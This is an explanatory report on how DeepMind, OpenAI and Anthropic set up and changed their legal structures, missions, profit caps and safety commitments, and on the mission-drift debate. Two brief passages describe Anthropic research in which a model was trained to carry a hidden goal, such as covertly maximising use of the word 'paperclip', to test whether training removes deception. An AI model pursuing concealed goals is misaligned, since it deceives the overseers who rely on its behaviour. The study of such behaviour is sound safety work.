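# How frontier AI labs' governance and alignment commitments developed

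## The labs, their founding aims and their legal forms

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The founders of three of the best known, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, started from the claim, unusual in business, that the technology they meant to build matters too much for ordinary commercial incentives to govern it. They stated a public mission for each lab when they set it up. All three labs now compete in an industry that requires enormous amounts of capital, and lawyers, former employees and the labs themselves disagree about what became of those missions.

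Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. Each lab defines it differently. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) note that OpenAI's definition refers to "economically valuable work", while Google DeepMind's refers to "most cognitive tasks". The definition can have financial consequences. Fletcher and Khan cite leaked documents in which OpenAI and its investor Microsoft tied the arrival of AGI to $100 billion in profits, under a deal that gave Microsoft no rights to AGI itself.

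### What the founders said

The neuroscientist Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in November 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, though the company's home page later gave the year as 2011. According to Hodson's 2019 magazine article *DeepMind and Google*, the company raised about £2 million, mostly from the investor Peter Thiel, and Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million.

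Hassabis still quotes DeepMind's original business plan: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." In the Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published, he makes clear that by "everything else" he chiefly meant science and medicine. DeepMind's home page in October 2014 gave the mission as just "Solve Intelligence". Suleyman recalls writing on the plan's front page that the company would build AGI "safely and ethically for the benefit of everyone", in a remark collected in Quotewise's *Mustafa Suleyman*. His recollection may well be accurate, but the source is a quotation site, and the mission on the 2014 page mentions neither safety nor public benefit.

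OpenAI began partly as an answer to Google's purchase of DeepMind. Its founders, among them Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, did not want a company answerable to shareholders to build AGI, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees. In its launch announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) called itself a nonprofit research company that would advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", "unconstrained by a need ...". Its funders committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. It would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. It also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the text Conn (2015) reprinted that day in *OpenAI Announced*.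 The copy now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware three days before the announcement, and a copy is included with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's register of charities. Under the certificate, the corporation's "specific purpose" is to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The public is meant to benefit from the results, and the corporation is to try to release its technology as open source "when applicable". It "is not organized for the private gain of any person". The purpose clause does not mention AGI, humanity or safety, though a later version names AGI and "all of humanity".

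All seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI. They told Vox (*The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*) that they left to build a safety-first company from the ground up. The seven, listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, include the siblings Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. They set up the company in 2021 with a public-benefit clause in its certificate of incorporation. Willison (2026) quotes the first version, under which the company would "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". In later versions, the purpose is the "long term benefit" of humanity. "Responsibly" is the only word in either wording that relates to safety, and neither defines what it requires.

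Meta reorganised its AI division as Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 (Bloomberg, 2025). Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI and also develops its own models under Suleyman, who now promises "humanist superintelligence for everyone". Musk already owned xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, when he went to court over OpenAI's plans (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

### Who controls, who profits and who can sue

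A company's legal form settles who picks its directors, who takes its profits, and who can go to court if the directors stray.

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and can remove them, and the profits belong to the shareholders. Only they can sue the directors for neglecting their duties, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* notes in explaining why its founders wanted a different structure. Lawyers disagree about how far directors may favour customers or the public, but every means of holding directors to account pushes them to serve the shareholders' financial interests. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) points out that Google's parent, Alphabet, is a company of this kind. Since Google bought DeepMind in 2014, any special protection for DeepMind's mission has therefore had to come from a contract or from the goodwill of Google's executives.

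A nonprofit has no shareholders. OpenAI's 2015 certificate ruled out capital stock and dedicated the organisation's property "irrevocably" to its purposes. It barred any share of the income from reaching directors, officers or other private persons. If OpenAI closed, whatever remained after debts would go to another charity or to a government. Nobody outside chose the directors, either. Under the bylaws the directors were also the only members, and the members elected the directors. (The certificate, oddly, provides that the corporation shall have no members at all.)

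A nonprofit has no shareholders who can sue to enforce its purpose, so enforcement falls to the state. *Not for Private Gain* names two officials with power to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose: the attorney general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and that of California, where it holds its charitable assets. Their power affected OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. OpenAI had proposed to move control of its business from the nonprofit to a new company, but on 5 May, after talks with both offices, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control, as Lawfare recounts. When the terms were final that October, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, referred to "a long and intensive negotiation" in a statement published by Delaware News (2025).

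OpenAI invented the capped-profit company and used the structure from 2019 to 2025. It put a for-profit company under the nonprofit and limited what investors could earn, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge. Only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The attorneys general kept their power to act because the nonprofit's directors still owed their duty to a charity.

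A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Shareholders elect the board, as in an ordinary company, unless the founding documents give that right to someone else, and they keep the profits without a cap. Anthropic has written that Delaware law "expressly permits" the balancing, while OpenAI's *Our structure* uses stronger language, describing its PBC as "required to advance its stated mission". Neither description gives the public a way to enforce the duty. Anthropic concedes that the form makes directors directly accountable only to stockholders. *Not for Private Gain* concludes that the only people able to sue over the balance are those with most to gain from favouring profit. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt, in a paper whose abstract appears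 on LexBlog, adds that Delaware designed the form for profit-making companies taking on a public purpose, whereas OpenAI adopted it as a mission-driven organisation making room for profit.

To address the weakness of the PBC, Anthropic let outsiders pick directors. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as the company's outside lawyers, explain how it works in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The shares have very little monetary value, but they let the trustees elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The company chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and appoint their own successors after consulting the company.

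Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", which serves an aim, in this case one that mirrors the company's. Most trusts instead serve named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees fail them. The company and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough can enforce Anthropic's trust, but ordinary members of the public cannot. A large enough majority of stockholders can amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

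A mission guardian is a director or trustee who is not accountable to investors and has the power to put the mission above profit. People disagree about whether any of these structures provides one in practice.

Some labs combine these forms. Since October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed all the directors of a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's trust shares power with the company's founders. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes a plan for a stock-market listing that gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters.

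### Binding purposes, public statements and promises

A company's purpose is legally binding when it is written into a document such as a certificate of incorporation and somebody has the right to enforce it. A company can usually change its public mission statement, such as one on its website or in a speech, whenever it likes. In research summarised in the University of Auckland's *OpenAI's evolution examined amid Musk lawsuit*, Alexandra Andhov and Ian Murray argue that confusing the two has hidden how far OpenAI has moved from its original purpose.

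OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, contains the line "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". This was a published principle that gained contractual force only when investors signed the 2019 agreements. It is easy to mistake for law because fiduciary duty is the legal term for the loyalty that a director or trustee owes. By contrast, the clause about open-source technology "when applicable" was in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation from the start.

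The line between a lab's public aims and its legal commitments is not always clear. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that when OpenAI applied for tax exemption in 2016, it gave the US tax authority nearly word for word the goal it had announced to the public. Whether such statements created enforceable obligations is a legal question, and OpenAI's lawyers have contested it. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) denied having breached what it called a "purported charitable trust".

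Binding terms can also be stronger than a mission statement. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the directors of OpenAI's PBC to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. But binding terms can be hard to inspect. AI Lab Watch, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, thought most of the certificate was standard corporate terms but warned that it would probably have missed a well-hidden loophole. It complained that crucial questions about power over the trust were answered in a separate agreement that outsiders could not read at the time.

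Besides stating their purposes, the labs have made commitments about how they would build AI. Many concern alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, and also the research on how to do so. In 2023, for example, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger set out to train a model with a hidden goal and test whether standard training methods would remove the deception.

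A safety framework is a lab's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A voluntary commitment is a promise to a government or the public that isn't enforced by law. For example, OpenAI promised in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

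### The main changes, 2010 to November 2026

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| November 2010 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind; Hodson reports a contract that puts any future AGI under an ethics board |
| December 2015 | OpenAI incorporates as a Delaware nonprofit |
| 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces its capped-profit company |
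| 2021 | Seven former OpenAI employees found Anthropic |
| 2023 | Anthropic creates the shares through which its trust elects directors, and publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman as chief executive and reinstates Altman within days |
| 2024 | OpenAI announces plans to end the limits on investors' profits |
| May 2025 | OpenAI agrees that its nonprofit will keep control |
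| October 2025 | OpenAI's business becomes a PBC, with conventional shares and no profit cap |
| October 2026 | Anthropic files to sell shares to the public |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's amended filing shows revenue of $33.2 billion for nine months and an operating loss of $1.26 billion, according to Lévesque |

### The question in dispute

The labs chose different legal forms, but in Lévesque's view they all end up resolving tensions "in favor of financial interest". Not everyone accepts that description, and those who do disagree about the cause. The questions are how much the founding missions governed what the labs did once large sums were at stake, and why they sometimes did not.

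The labs say that nobody can make frontier AI safe without building it, and that building it takes commercial capital, so earning money serves the mission. On the mission-drift account, the founders meant what they said, but funders and employees with money at stake gradually pulled the labs towards commercial priorities. Sceptics think the mission was never much of a constraint and was useful from the start for recruiting scarce researchers and keeping founders in control. On the competition account, a lab that keeps a burdensome promise alone falls behind rivals that made no such promise, however sincere its people are.

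## The labs' own account: safe AI at the frontier needs commercial capital

OpenAI and Anthropic give different reasons why a lab with a public mission has to make money. OpenAI cites its own history, in which donations fell short, computing became more expensive, and the company changed its structure as it needed more money. Anthropic argues that nobody can learn to make powerful models safe without powerful models to study. Both conclude that a lab without commercial capital falls behind the frontier and loses its influence over how AI turns out.

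### From donations to investors

OpenAI's funders committed $1 billion in 2015, and the nonprofit received roughly a quarter of that. OpenAI (2024) gives the figures in a post arguing for a new structure: $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, plus credits and discounts for cloud computing. Amazon's credits and discounts were worth $1.8 million, and Microsoft's and Google's at least $50 million each. OpenAI does not explain in the post why so much of the pledge went unpaid. The shortfall would be stronger evidence that charitable funding was limited if donors refused to pay than if nobody asked them.

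In its first years OpenAI thought progress depended more on top researchers' ideas than on supercomputers, but later evidence contradicted that view. In the mid-2010s the computing power (or "compute") used to train the largest models was growing about tenfold a year, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). In 2019 several future founders of Anthropic worked out "scaling laws", which showed that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. Chips were getting cheaper far more slowly than compute use was growing, so a donation that covered one year's largest training run would have covered only a fraction of the next year's.

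By March 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars. It has since said that it estimated at the time that building AGI would cost around $10 billion, about forty times the $240 million donors had given. In 2026 Altman testified in Musk's lawsuit that a for-profit company was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. As a defendant he had a strong reason to say so, but the gap between the donations and the estimate is hard to dismiss.

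### How the profit cap worked

With the capped-profit company, OpenAI tried to raise money from investors without promising them everything the technology might earn. It negotiated a cap on returns with each investor in advance, and for the first round the cap was 100 times the sum invested (OpenAI, 2019). TechCrunch gave the example at the time of a $10 million investment, whose returns would be capped at $1 billion. If that stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

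OpenAI called its hundredfold cap on returns "commensurate with the risks in front of us", though a cap that high may sound like no limit. The AI researcher Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, compared it to the returns from a very early investment. As a rough calculation, if an investment either reaches its cap or loses everything, an investor breaks even on average with a 1 in 100 chance of success when the cap is 100 times the investment, and with a 1 in 8 chance when it is 8 times. Riskier investments therefore need higher caps, and a company can offer a lower cap as its chance of success improves.

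In 2021 Altman said that OpenAI's profit cap was "single digits now", apparently meaning for new investors, according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. Because OpenAI had no general cap, the post describes it as a company that tends to negotiate profit caps rather than a "capped-profit company". The post also cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate a cap doubles in under four years and grows about sixfold in ten. If the reports were right, OpenAI had arranged to loosen the cap well before it proposed to remove it.

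### Microsoft's money and the AGI clause

The new company raised more than $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft, all in 2019. Microsoft promised $10 billion in 2023, according to ProMarket's history of the restructuring. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, thought the first billion was enough to change OpenAI's direction. "You have to generate a return," he said, as quoted by Contrary Research.

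In March 2019 OpenAI planned to focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. But by 2020, to raise more capital, it needed to show that its technology could bring in revenue before AGI, and it built its first product.

OpenAI says that selling a product has helped its mission. It taught staff that safety in real use differs from what they had expected in the lab, and it let the company start spreading the benefits of AI without waiting for AGI. By the end of 2024, more than 300 million people were using ChatGPT every week, most of them for free. This is probably the best part of OpenAI's case, because the founders had promised to distribute AI broadly, and a free chatbot does more for that aim than a research paper.

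Under its contract, Microsoft had rights only to OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's nonprofit board was to decide when AGI had arrived. In principle, this protected OpenAI's mission by excluding the technology that mattered most to it from Microsoft's rights.

How much protection the clause gave depended on the definition. Fletcher and Khan cite leaked documents that set a test of $100 billion in profit. Under that test, Microsoft could keep its rights to a system that outperformed people at most work if OpenAI's profits had not reached that amount.

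### The December 2024 proposal

OpenAI extended the same argument in a December 2024 post. Large companies were by then investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and OpenAI again needed more capital than it had imagined. It wrote that investors were willing to provide it, but that at this scale they "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

Conventional equity means ordinary shares, which are fractions of a company with no cap on their returns. Investors know how to value and resell them. A capped stake is harder to value because its worth depends on a privately negotiated multiple and on the multiples other investors obtained.

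OpenAI also said it needed a new structure because, under the existing one, directors could not weigh investors' interests directly and the nonprofit could do little beyond controlling the business. It planned to turn the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which would "run and control" OpenAI's operations and business. The nonprofit would own some of the shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. OpenAI said this would make the nonprofit "one of the best resourced non-profits in history", with its own leadership and staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

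OpenAI proposed ending both the cap and the nonprofit's control. Its evidence about investors mostly concerns the cap. It gave much less support for ending the nonprofit's control, mainly the argument that a nonprofit with money and staff could do more good than one whose main job is oversight.

The nonprofit would also have given up something valuable. Under the 2019 design it was owed everything above the caps on returns, and OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. Such a claim pays little if the company does moderately well and an enormous amount if it builds AGI, while a fixed share of the company pays something in both cases. OpenAI could fairly answer that a charity can sell shares and spend the proceeds now, while the excess over a hundredfold return might never exist. But the nonprofit was set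 up to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, so it had most reason to care about the outcome in which OpenAI builds AGI, and the old claim paid best in that outcome.

### Anthropic's version: research needs frontier models

Anthropic never had to explain a change from charity to company, because it was a company from the start. In its *Core views* it gave four reasons for working with the largest models:

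- The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from a written set of principles with less human feedback.
- Researchers need to see how methods hold up as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models can produce convincing evidence of it.

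Anthropic argued in a footnote that safety researchers need more than ordinary interface access to other companies' models, because studying a model's internal workings, or how training changes it, requires building models in-house. In Hubinger's deception experiment, for example, Vox reports that the team trained a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, to have a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. They could not have done this by typing questions into another company's chatbot.

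The footnote's argument about access is convincing, but it does not settle how close to the frontier a safety lab must be. Anthropic admitted in 2023 that it did not want its research to speed up the release of dangerous technology, but also did not want the most careful researchers stuck with systems "far behind the frontier". Its own history shows that a lab can study a capable model for a while without releasing it. Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022, chose to use it for safety research first, and began releasing it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

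Holding back a model is easiest while training is cheap. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its operating expenses, against revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. The need for capital had already led the company to compromise on a principle. In a leaked message from July 2025, quoted in The Economist, Dario Amodei told staff why Anthropic would seek money from Gulf states, writing that "No bad person should ever profit from our success" was a difficult principle on which to run a business.

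Amodei also argues that safety helps sales. He told Fortune that businesses want models they can control and understand, according to a summary of the interview in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). On this view, a company that makes its models more dependable is doing safety research and improving its product at once. Anthropic made a related point in 2023 about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people prefer. The method has commercial value, and some people in the field doubted that it was "really" safety research, but Anthropic believed it was.

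The last part of Anthropic's case is what Amodei calls the "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure pushes its rivals to copy them. Amodei's best example is recruitment. Anthropic asks candidates who choose it because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, Amodei says, those companies "become much more interested" (quoted by the blogger Zvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). In a reply to a critic in October 2026, Amodei wrote that these forces are "hugely more effective" when the company using them is at the frontier.

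Anthropic has shown that customers can pay for nearly all of a frontier lab's operations. According to the prospectus it filed in 2026 before selling shares to the public, the company lost about $1.75 on its operations for every dollar of revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, by Lévesque's figures, it lost $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, or less than four cents per dollar. The prospectus also shows a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing notes the company had issued to raise money. OpenAI never came near this scale on donations.

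### What investors asked for

OpenAI's need for capital does not by itself show that it had to drop profit caps or nonprofit control. With both in place, it raised its first $1 billion from Microsoft and secured a promise of $10 billion more. Together those sums exceed its 2019 estimate of what it would need to build AGI, though that estimate later grew.

By 2024 investors were setting conditions. In October of that year OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, which press reports said would become debt if the company did not convert to a for-profit within two years. Unlike an equity investment, debt is owed even if the company does badly, and OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year. The condition gave its board a strong reason to finish the conversion, whatever the directors thought of its merits.

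SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set a similar condition in 2025. It could cut a $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by the end of the year, according to the New York Times report that ProMarket cites. In May, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control while turning its business into a public benefit corporation. Altman told reporters that SoftBank remained committed to the full amount. If Altman's account was right, OpenAI's largest conditional investor was willing to accept nonprofit control, though Microsoft had not yet approved the revised plan.

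Anthropic's fundraising points the same way. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) reported that Anthropic set out to raise $5 billion in September 2025 and raised $13 billion, while much of OpenAI's valuation still depended on its conversion. Anthropic's investors had accepted a trust with the power to choose directors.

Buyers of Anthropic's public shares accepted even less influence, because together they cannot outvote the founders' 50.1% (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). Anthropic still raised $81 billion in November 2026, in what The Week's *Anthropic* calls the largest initial public offering in history.

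So investors will pay very large sums for shares that give them almost no control, provided their returns are uncapped. This weakens OpenAI's case for ending nonprofit control, but not its case against the cap. An investor choosing between a capped stake in OpenAI and an uncapped one in a rival has good reason to prefer the rival unless OpenAI offers a lower price or better odds. The comparison with Anthropic is imperfect because its founders own shares and gain when its investors do, whereas nonprofit directors with no stake might worry an investor more.

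OpenAI might also have been able to raise enough under a higher cap, but nobody tested that in public. OpenAI would answer that testing it was too risky, because once rivals are spending hundreds of billions, a lab that takes two years to find out how strict a limit investors will tolerate may no longer be at the frontier.

### How much safety the money buys

Anthropic has no cap to defend, so its argument has to be tested by what it does with its position. In September 2026 it reported that safety work took up about 6% of its AI research compute in a sample week in July, according to the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The prospectus gives no figure for safety spending. Six per cent is low for a company that gives safety research as a main reason for existing, though the share depends on what counts as safety, since some work on making models dependable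 could be classified either way. Still, 6% of a frontier lab's research compute may well be more than an independent institute could afford.

The race to the top is harder to check. Other labs have published safety frameworks resembling Anthropic's, but Dubach (2026) points out in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from regulators could explain the resemblance just as well. It is also unclear how far ahead a company must be to set an example. After the White House accord on AI in September 2026, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". According to Zvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei later accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Zvi also reads Amodei's latest essay as conceding that a lab can race to the top from second place. If so, the argument justifies staying near the frontier but not trying to lead.

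The argument also has no obvious limit. In 2023 Anthropic planned to promise that it would develop models beyond a certain level only if they met safety standards. By 2026 it was arguing that if a careful lab paused alone, "responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research" (quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*). That may be true, but the same reasoning would excuse building almost any model, as long as a less careful rival was building one too.

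Amodei replies by pointing to what Anthropic has given up. In an essay quoted in Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026), he wrote that the filters that block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. The filters also block legitimate biologists, and competitors advertise looser rules. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding security flaws, in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June. In the meantime, it offered them only to selected partners for cyberdefence, and Amodei believes it probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. Anthropic also refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, including those that operate through third countries. Zvi, who is often critical of the company, agrees that it gave up a lot by making such choices, but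 thinks that in several cases other considerations left it little choice.

These costs are real, and a company that cared only about profit would probably have avoided some of them. But a fast-growing company can absorb them. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that by the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $131 billion of it in cash and short-term investments. It was not short of money when it went to the stock market, but it had to cover future commitments for chips and data centres, which the Los Angeles Times put at roughly $500 billion and Zvi at about $800 billion.

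Anthropic must pay much of that sum whether or not it uses the computing. The company warns investors that its governance may lead to decisions that conflict with their "short-, medium- or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. A four-month delay to one model was such a decision, and Anthropic could afford it. If it held back its best models for a year or two, it would still have to pay most of its bills.

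## The mission-drift account: funders and employees pull a lab towards profit

Anthropic has signed contracts for chips and data centres that would make a long delay to its models expensive, whoever sat on its board. Legal scholars who write about mission drift, a gradual move from an organisation's original purpose towards commercial priorities, start from pressures like this one. They argue that a lab can drift even if its founders are entirely sincere, because it depends on investors, staff and suppliers who gain when it grows quickly.

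### Why weakening shareholders was not enough

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales developed a theory of "amoral drift" in companies with many small shareholders. Suppose a company spends money to avoid polluting, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers a high price for it. Most shareholders might prefer a clean company, but none owns enough shares to decide the outcome, so each feels little responsibility for it and sells. Directors who want to keep control anticipate such a bid and adopt the dirty, profitable policy themselves.

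The usual remedy is to move power from shareholders to the board, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did so. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, argues that they guarded against the wrong group. Neither lab had many outside shareholders at the time, but both had employees and suppliers whom they could not do without and who also held a stake in their future profits. The chapter calls these people and companies "superstakeholders".

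A young AI company needs skilled researchers and enormous computing power, but it rarely has the cash to pay for both. Banks are reluctant to lend to a business with such uncertain prospects, so the company pays partly in equity, a share of the company that may one day be worth a great deal.

Equity can make employees more willing to take risks. Someone who works only for a salary prefers a stable employer, since a gamble that succeeds brings no extra pay and one that fails may leave them without a job. But if a rushed release has an even chance of tripling the company's value or destroying it, an employee with $1 million in equity ends up with $3 million or nothing, an average of $1.5 million, and may well favour the release.

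OpenAI's staff had a lot of money tied up in the company. In February 2024 they could sell equity to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. A stake worth $1 million at the old price would have sold for about $2.76 million at the new one, if new shares had not diluted it. (The chapter calls this a rise of nearly 300%, but the figures give about 176%.) When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, outside investors began pulling out of deals to buy staff equity and considered valuing it at zero. An employee with equity therefore stood to lose the whole stake if OpenAI collapsed, but very little by moving to Microsoft, which had promised everyone a job.

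Superstakeholders also have more power than ordinary shareholders. A shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell or sue, whereas researchers can resign together and a cloud provider can switch off the servers. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft did that. The nonprofit's directors had no shareholders to answer to, and the chapter suggests they were also too far from daily business to foresee how staff and Microsoft would react to Altman's firing. The directors reinstated him within days.

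The chapter presents this reading of the crisis as speculation. Equity would explain why nearly all the staff threatened to leave, but so would loyalty to Altman or a belief that the board had acted badly. Separating these motives would require evidence such as whether employees with little equity signed as readily as those with a lot.

### Suppliers, and the stakes at Anthropic

A cap on investment returns does not limit what an investor can earn as a lab's supplier. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, points out that large technology companies often invest for strategic reasons, such as early access to a startup's technology or higher sales of cloud computing. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is thought to have consisted of cloud credits. The cap on Microsoft's returns from its stake did not apply to what it could earn by selling OpenAI more computing.

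Anthropic has a similar arrangement with its suppliers. In Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat*, Evan LeFlore of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, said that companies selling Anthropic computing power also buy its stock, and that Anthropic spends the money "straight back with them". LeFlore was worried about financial stability, but the arrangement also fits the chapter's description of a superstakeholder.

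Anthropic employees now hold far more equity than OpenAI employees did in 2023. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reported for NPR that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, or about $44 million each on average. If that total includes the seven founders, who hold more than $20 billion apiece, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. Even then, a safety delay that cut the share price by 10% would cost the average non-founder up to $1.7 million on paper. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard Law School professor, told NPR that stakes of this size could influence how staff approach decisions about risk.

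The chapter considers two ways to weaken the pull towards profit. A lab could grant staff more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if it did not. But somebody has to measure safety, and a board that has itself drifted could adjust the measurements. Such awards also typically pay out after three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear.

A lab could instead borrow money and pay its staff and suppliers in cash. One proposed bond would not have to be repaid if the company met its social goals. Another proposal is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would shrink everybody else's stake. If the new shares came to a tenth of the company, a $1 million holding would fall to $900,000. Lenders would be hard to find, because few people with billions to lend will accept a poor return for the sake of a mission.

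### Giving way without bad faith

Weiss uses a worked example to explain why a conscientious director might give in to a funder. The director cares only about society's interests and controls a startup that is nearly out of cash. Its product would bring society a net benefit of 5 units if released now. Adding a safety feature would raise that to 15 but make the product less profitable, and the investor threatens to withdraw all funding unless the director releases the product immediately. The director releases it without the feature, because society would get nothing if the company closed. As a result of the threat, society gets 10 units less than it would have with the feature.

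If the unmodified product would instead do 5 units of net harm, the same director lets the company close. Society still loses, because the product would have done 5 units of good with the feature. Only a director determined to avoid risk no matter what would be unaffected by this kind of pressure, and that director would also block products that do more good than harm.

Weiss's example helps the drift account by showing that it doesn't require anyone to have bad motives. It also makes the account harder to test, because an outsider sees the same unprotected product whether the director was greedy or was forced to go along. The example depends on the investor's threat to shut the lab down being credible. An investor with billions already in a lab would destroy its own stake by carrying out that threat, so a bold director might refuse. The example therefore fits a startup with one funder and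 no money better than it fits Anthropic in late 2026.

### OpenAI, one structure after another

Alexandra Andhov and Ian Murray trace mission drift through OpenAI's three successive structures. According to the University of Auckland's summary of their paper, OpenAI put safeguards in place at each stage, and then a small group of key funders, its commercial relationships and its need for capital weakened them. Charitable status was meant to remove the profit motive from building powerful AI. The capped-profit company allowed profit within limits, and the 2025 conversion to a public benefit corporation lifted those limits.

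Andhov and Murray's main evidence that legal powers were not enough is the board's retreat over Altman, which they attribute to pressure from investors, above all Microsoft. The Harvard chapter gives employees a larger role in the retreat. Andhov and Murray also object that the people overseeing OpenAI are still not properly independent of the people running it. Ebrahim provides some evidence for this in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. He found that all but one of the directors sit on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it is supposed to supervise.

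They read OpenAI's original purpose as a duty about how AI is developed and distributed, so they don't accept giving away money earned from AI as a substitute. The Foundation has set aside large sums for causes such as curing diseases, but Andhov says the mission has been "hollowed out and housed elsewhere", in a body with no direct control over the commercial business. That goes too far, since the Foundation appoints every director of the company. It has power over the business, but nobody yet knows whether it would use that power against the company's commercial interests.

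Andhov and Murray also cite OpenAI's agreement to supply AI to the US Department of War as a sign that a focus on revenue raises the risk of drift. The agreement is weaker evidence, because the 2015 purpose clause does not mention military work and a lab might take such a contract for reasons other than money.

They call the 2025 conversion "little more than a structural exercise". Goldblatt, another critic, argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that the new structure does create real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers". In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that the two attorneys general obtained, and judges the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

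### Three legal forms with similar results

The history of one company cannot show whether a better structure would have kept it to its mission, so Lévesque compares Google, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI in its successive forms and with Anthropic, which combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. Lévesque finds that all three converge on what the market rewards when the mission becomes expensive, whereas they should behave differently if legal form controlled conduct.

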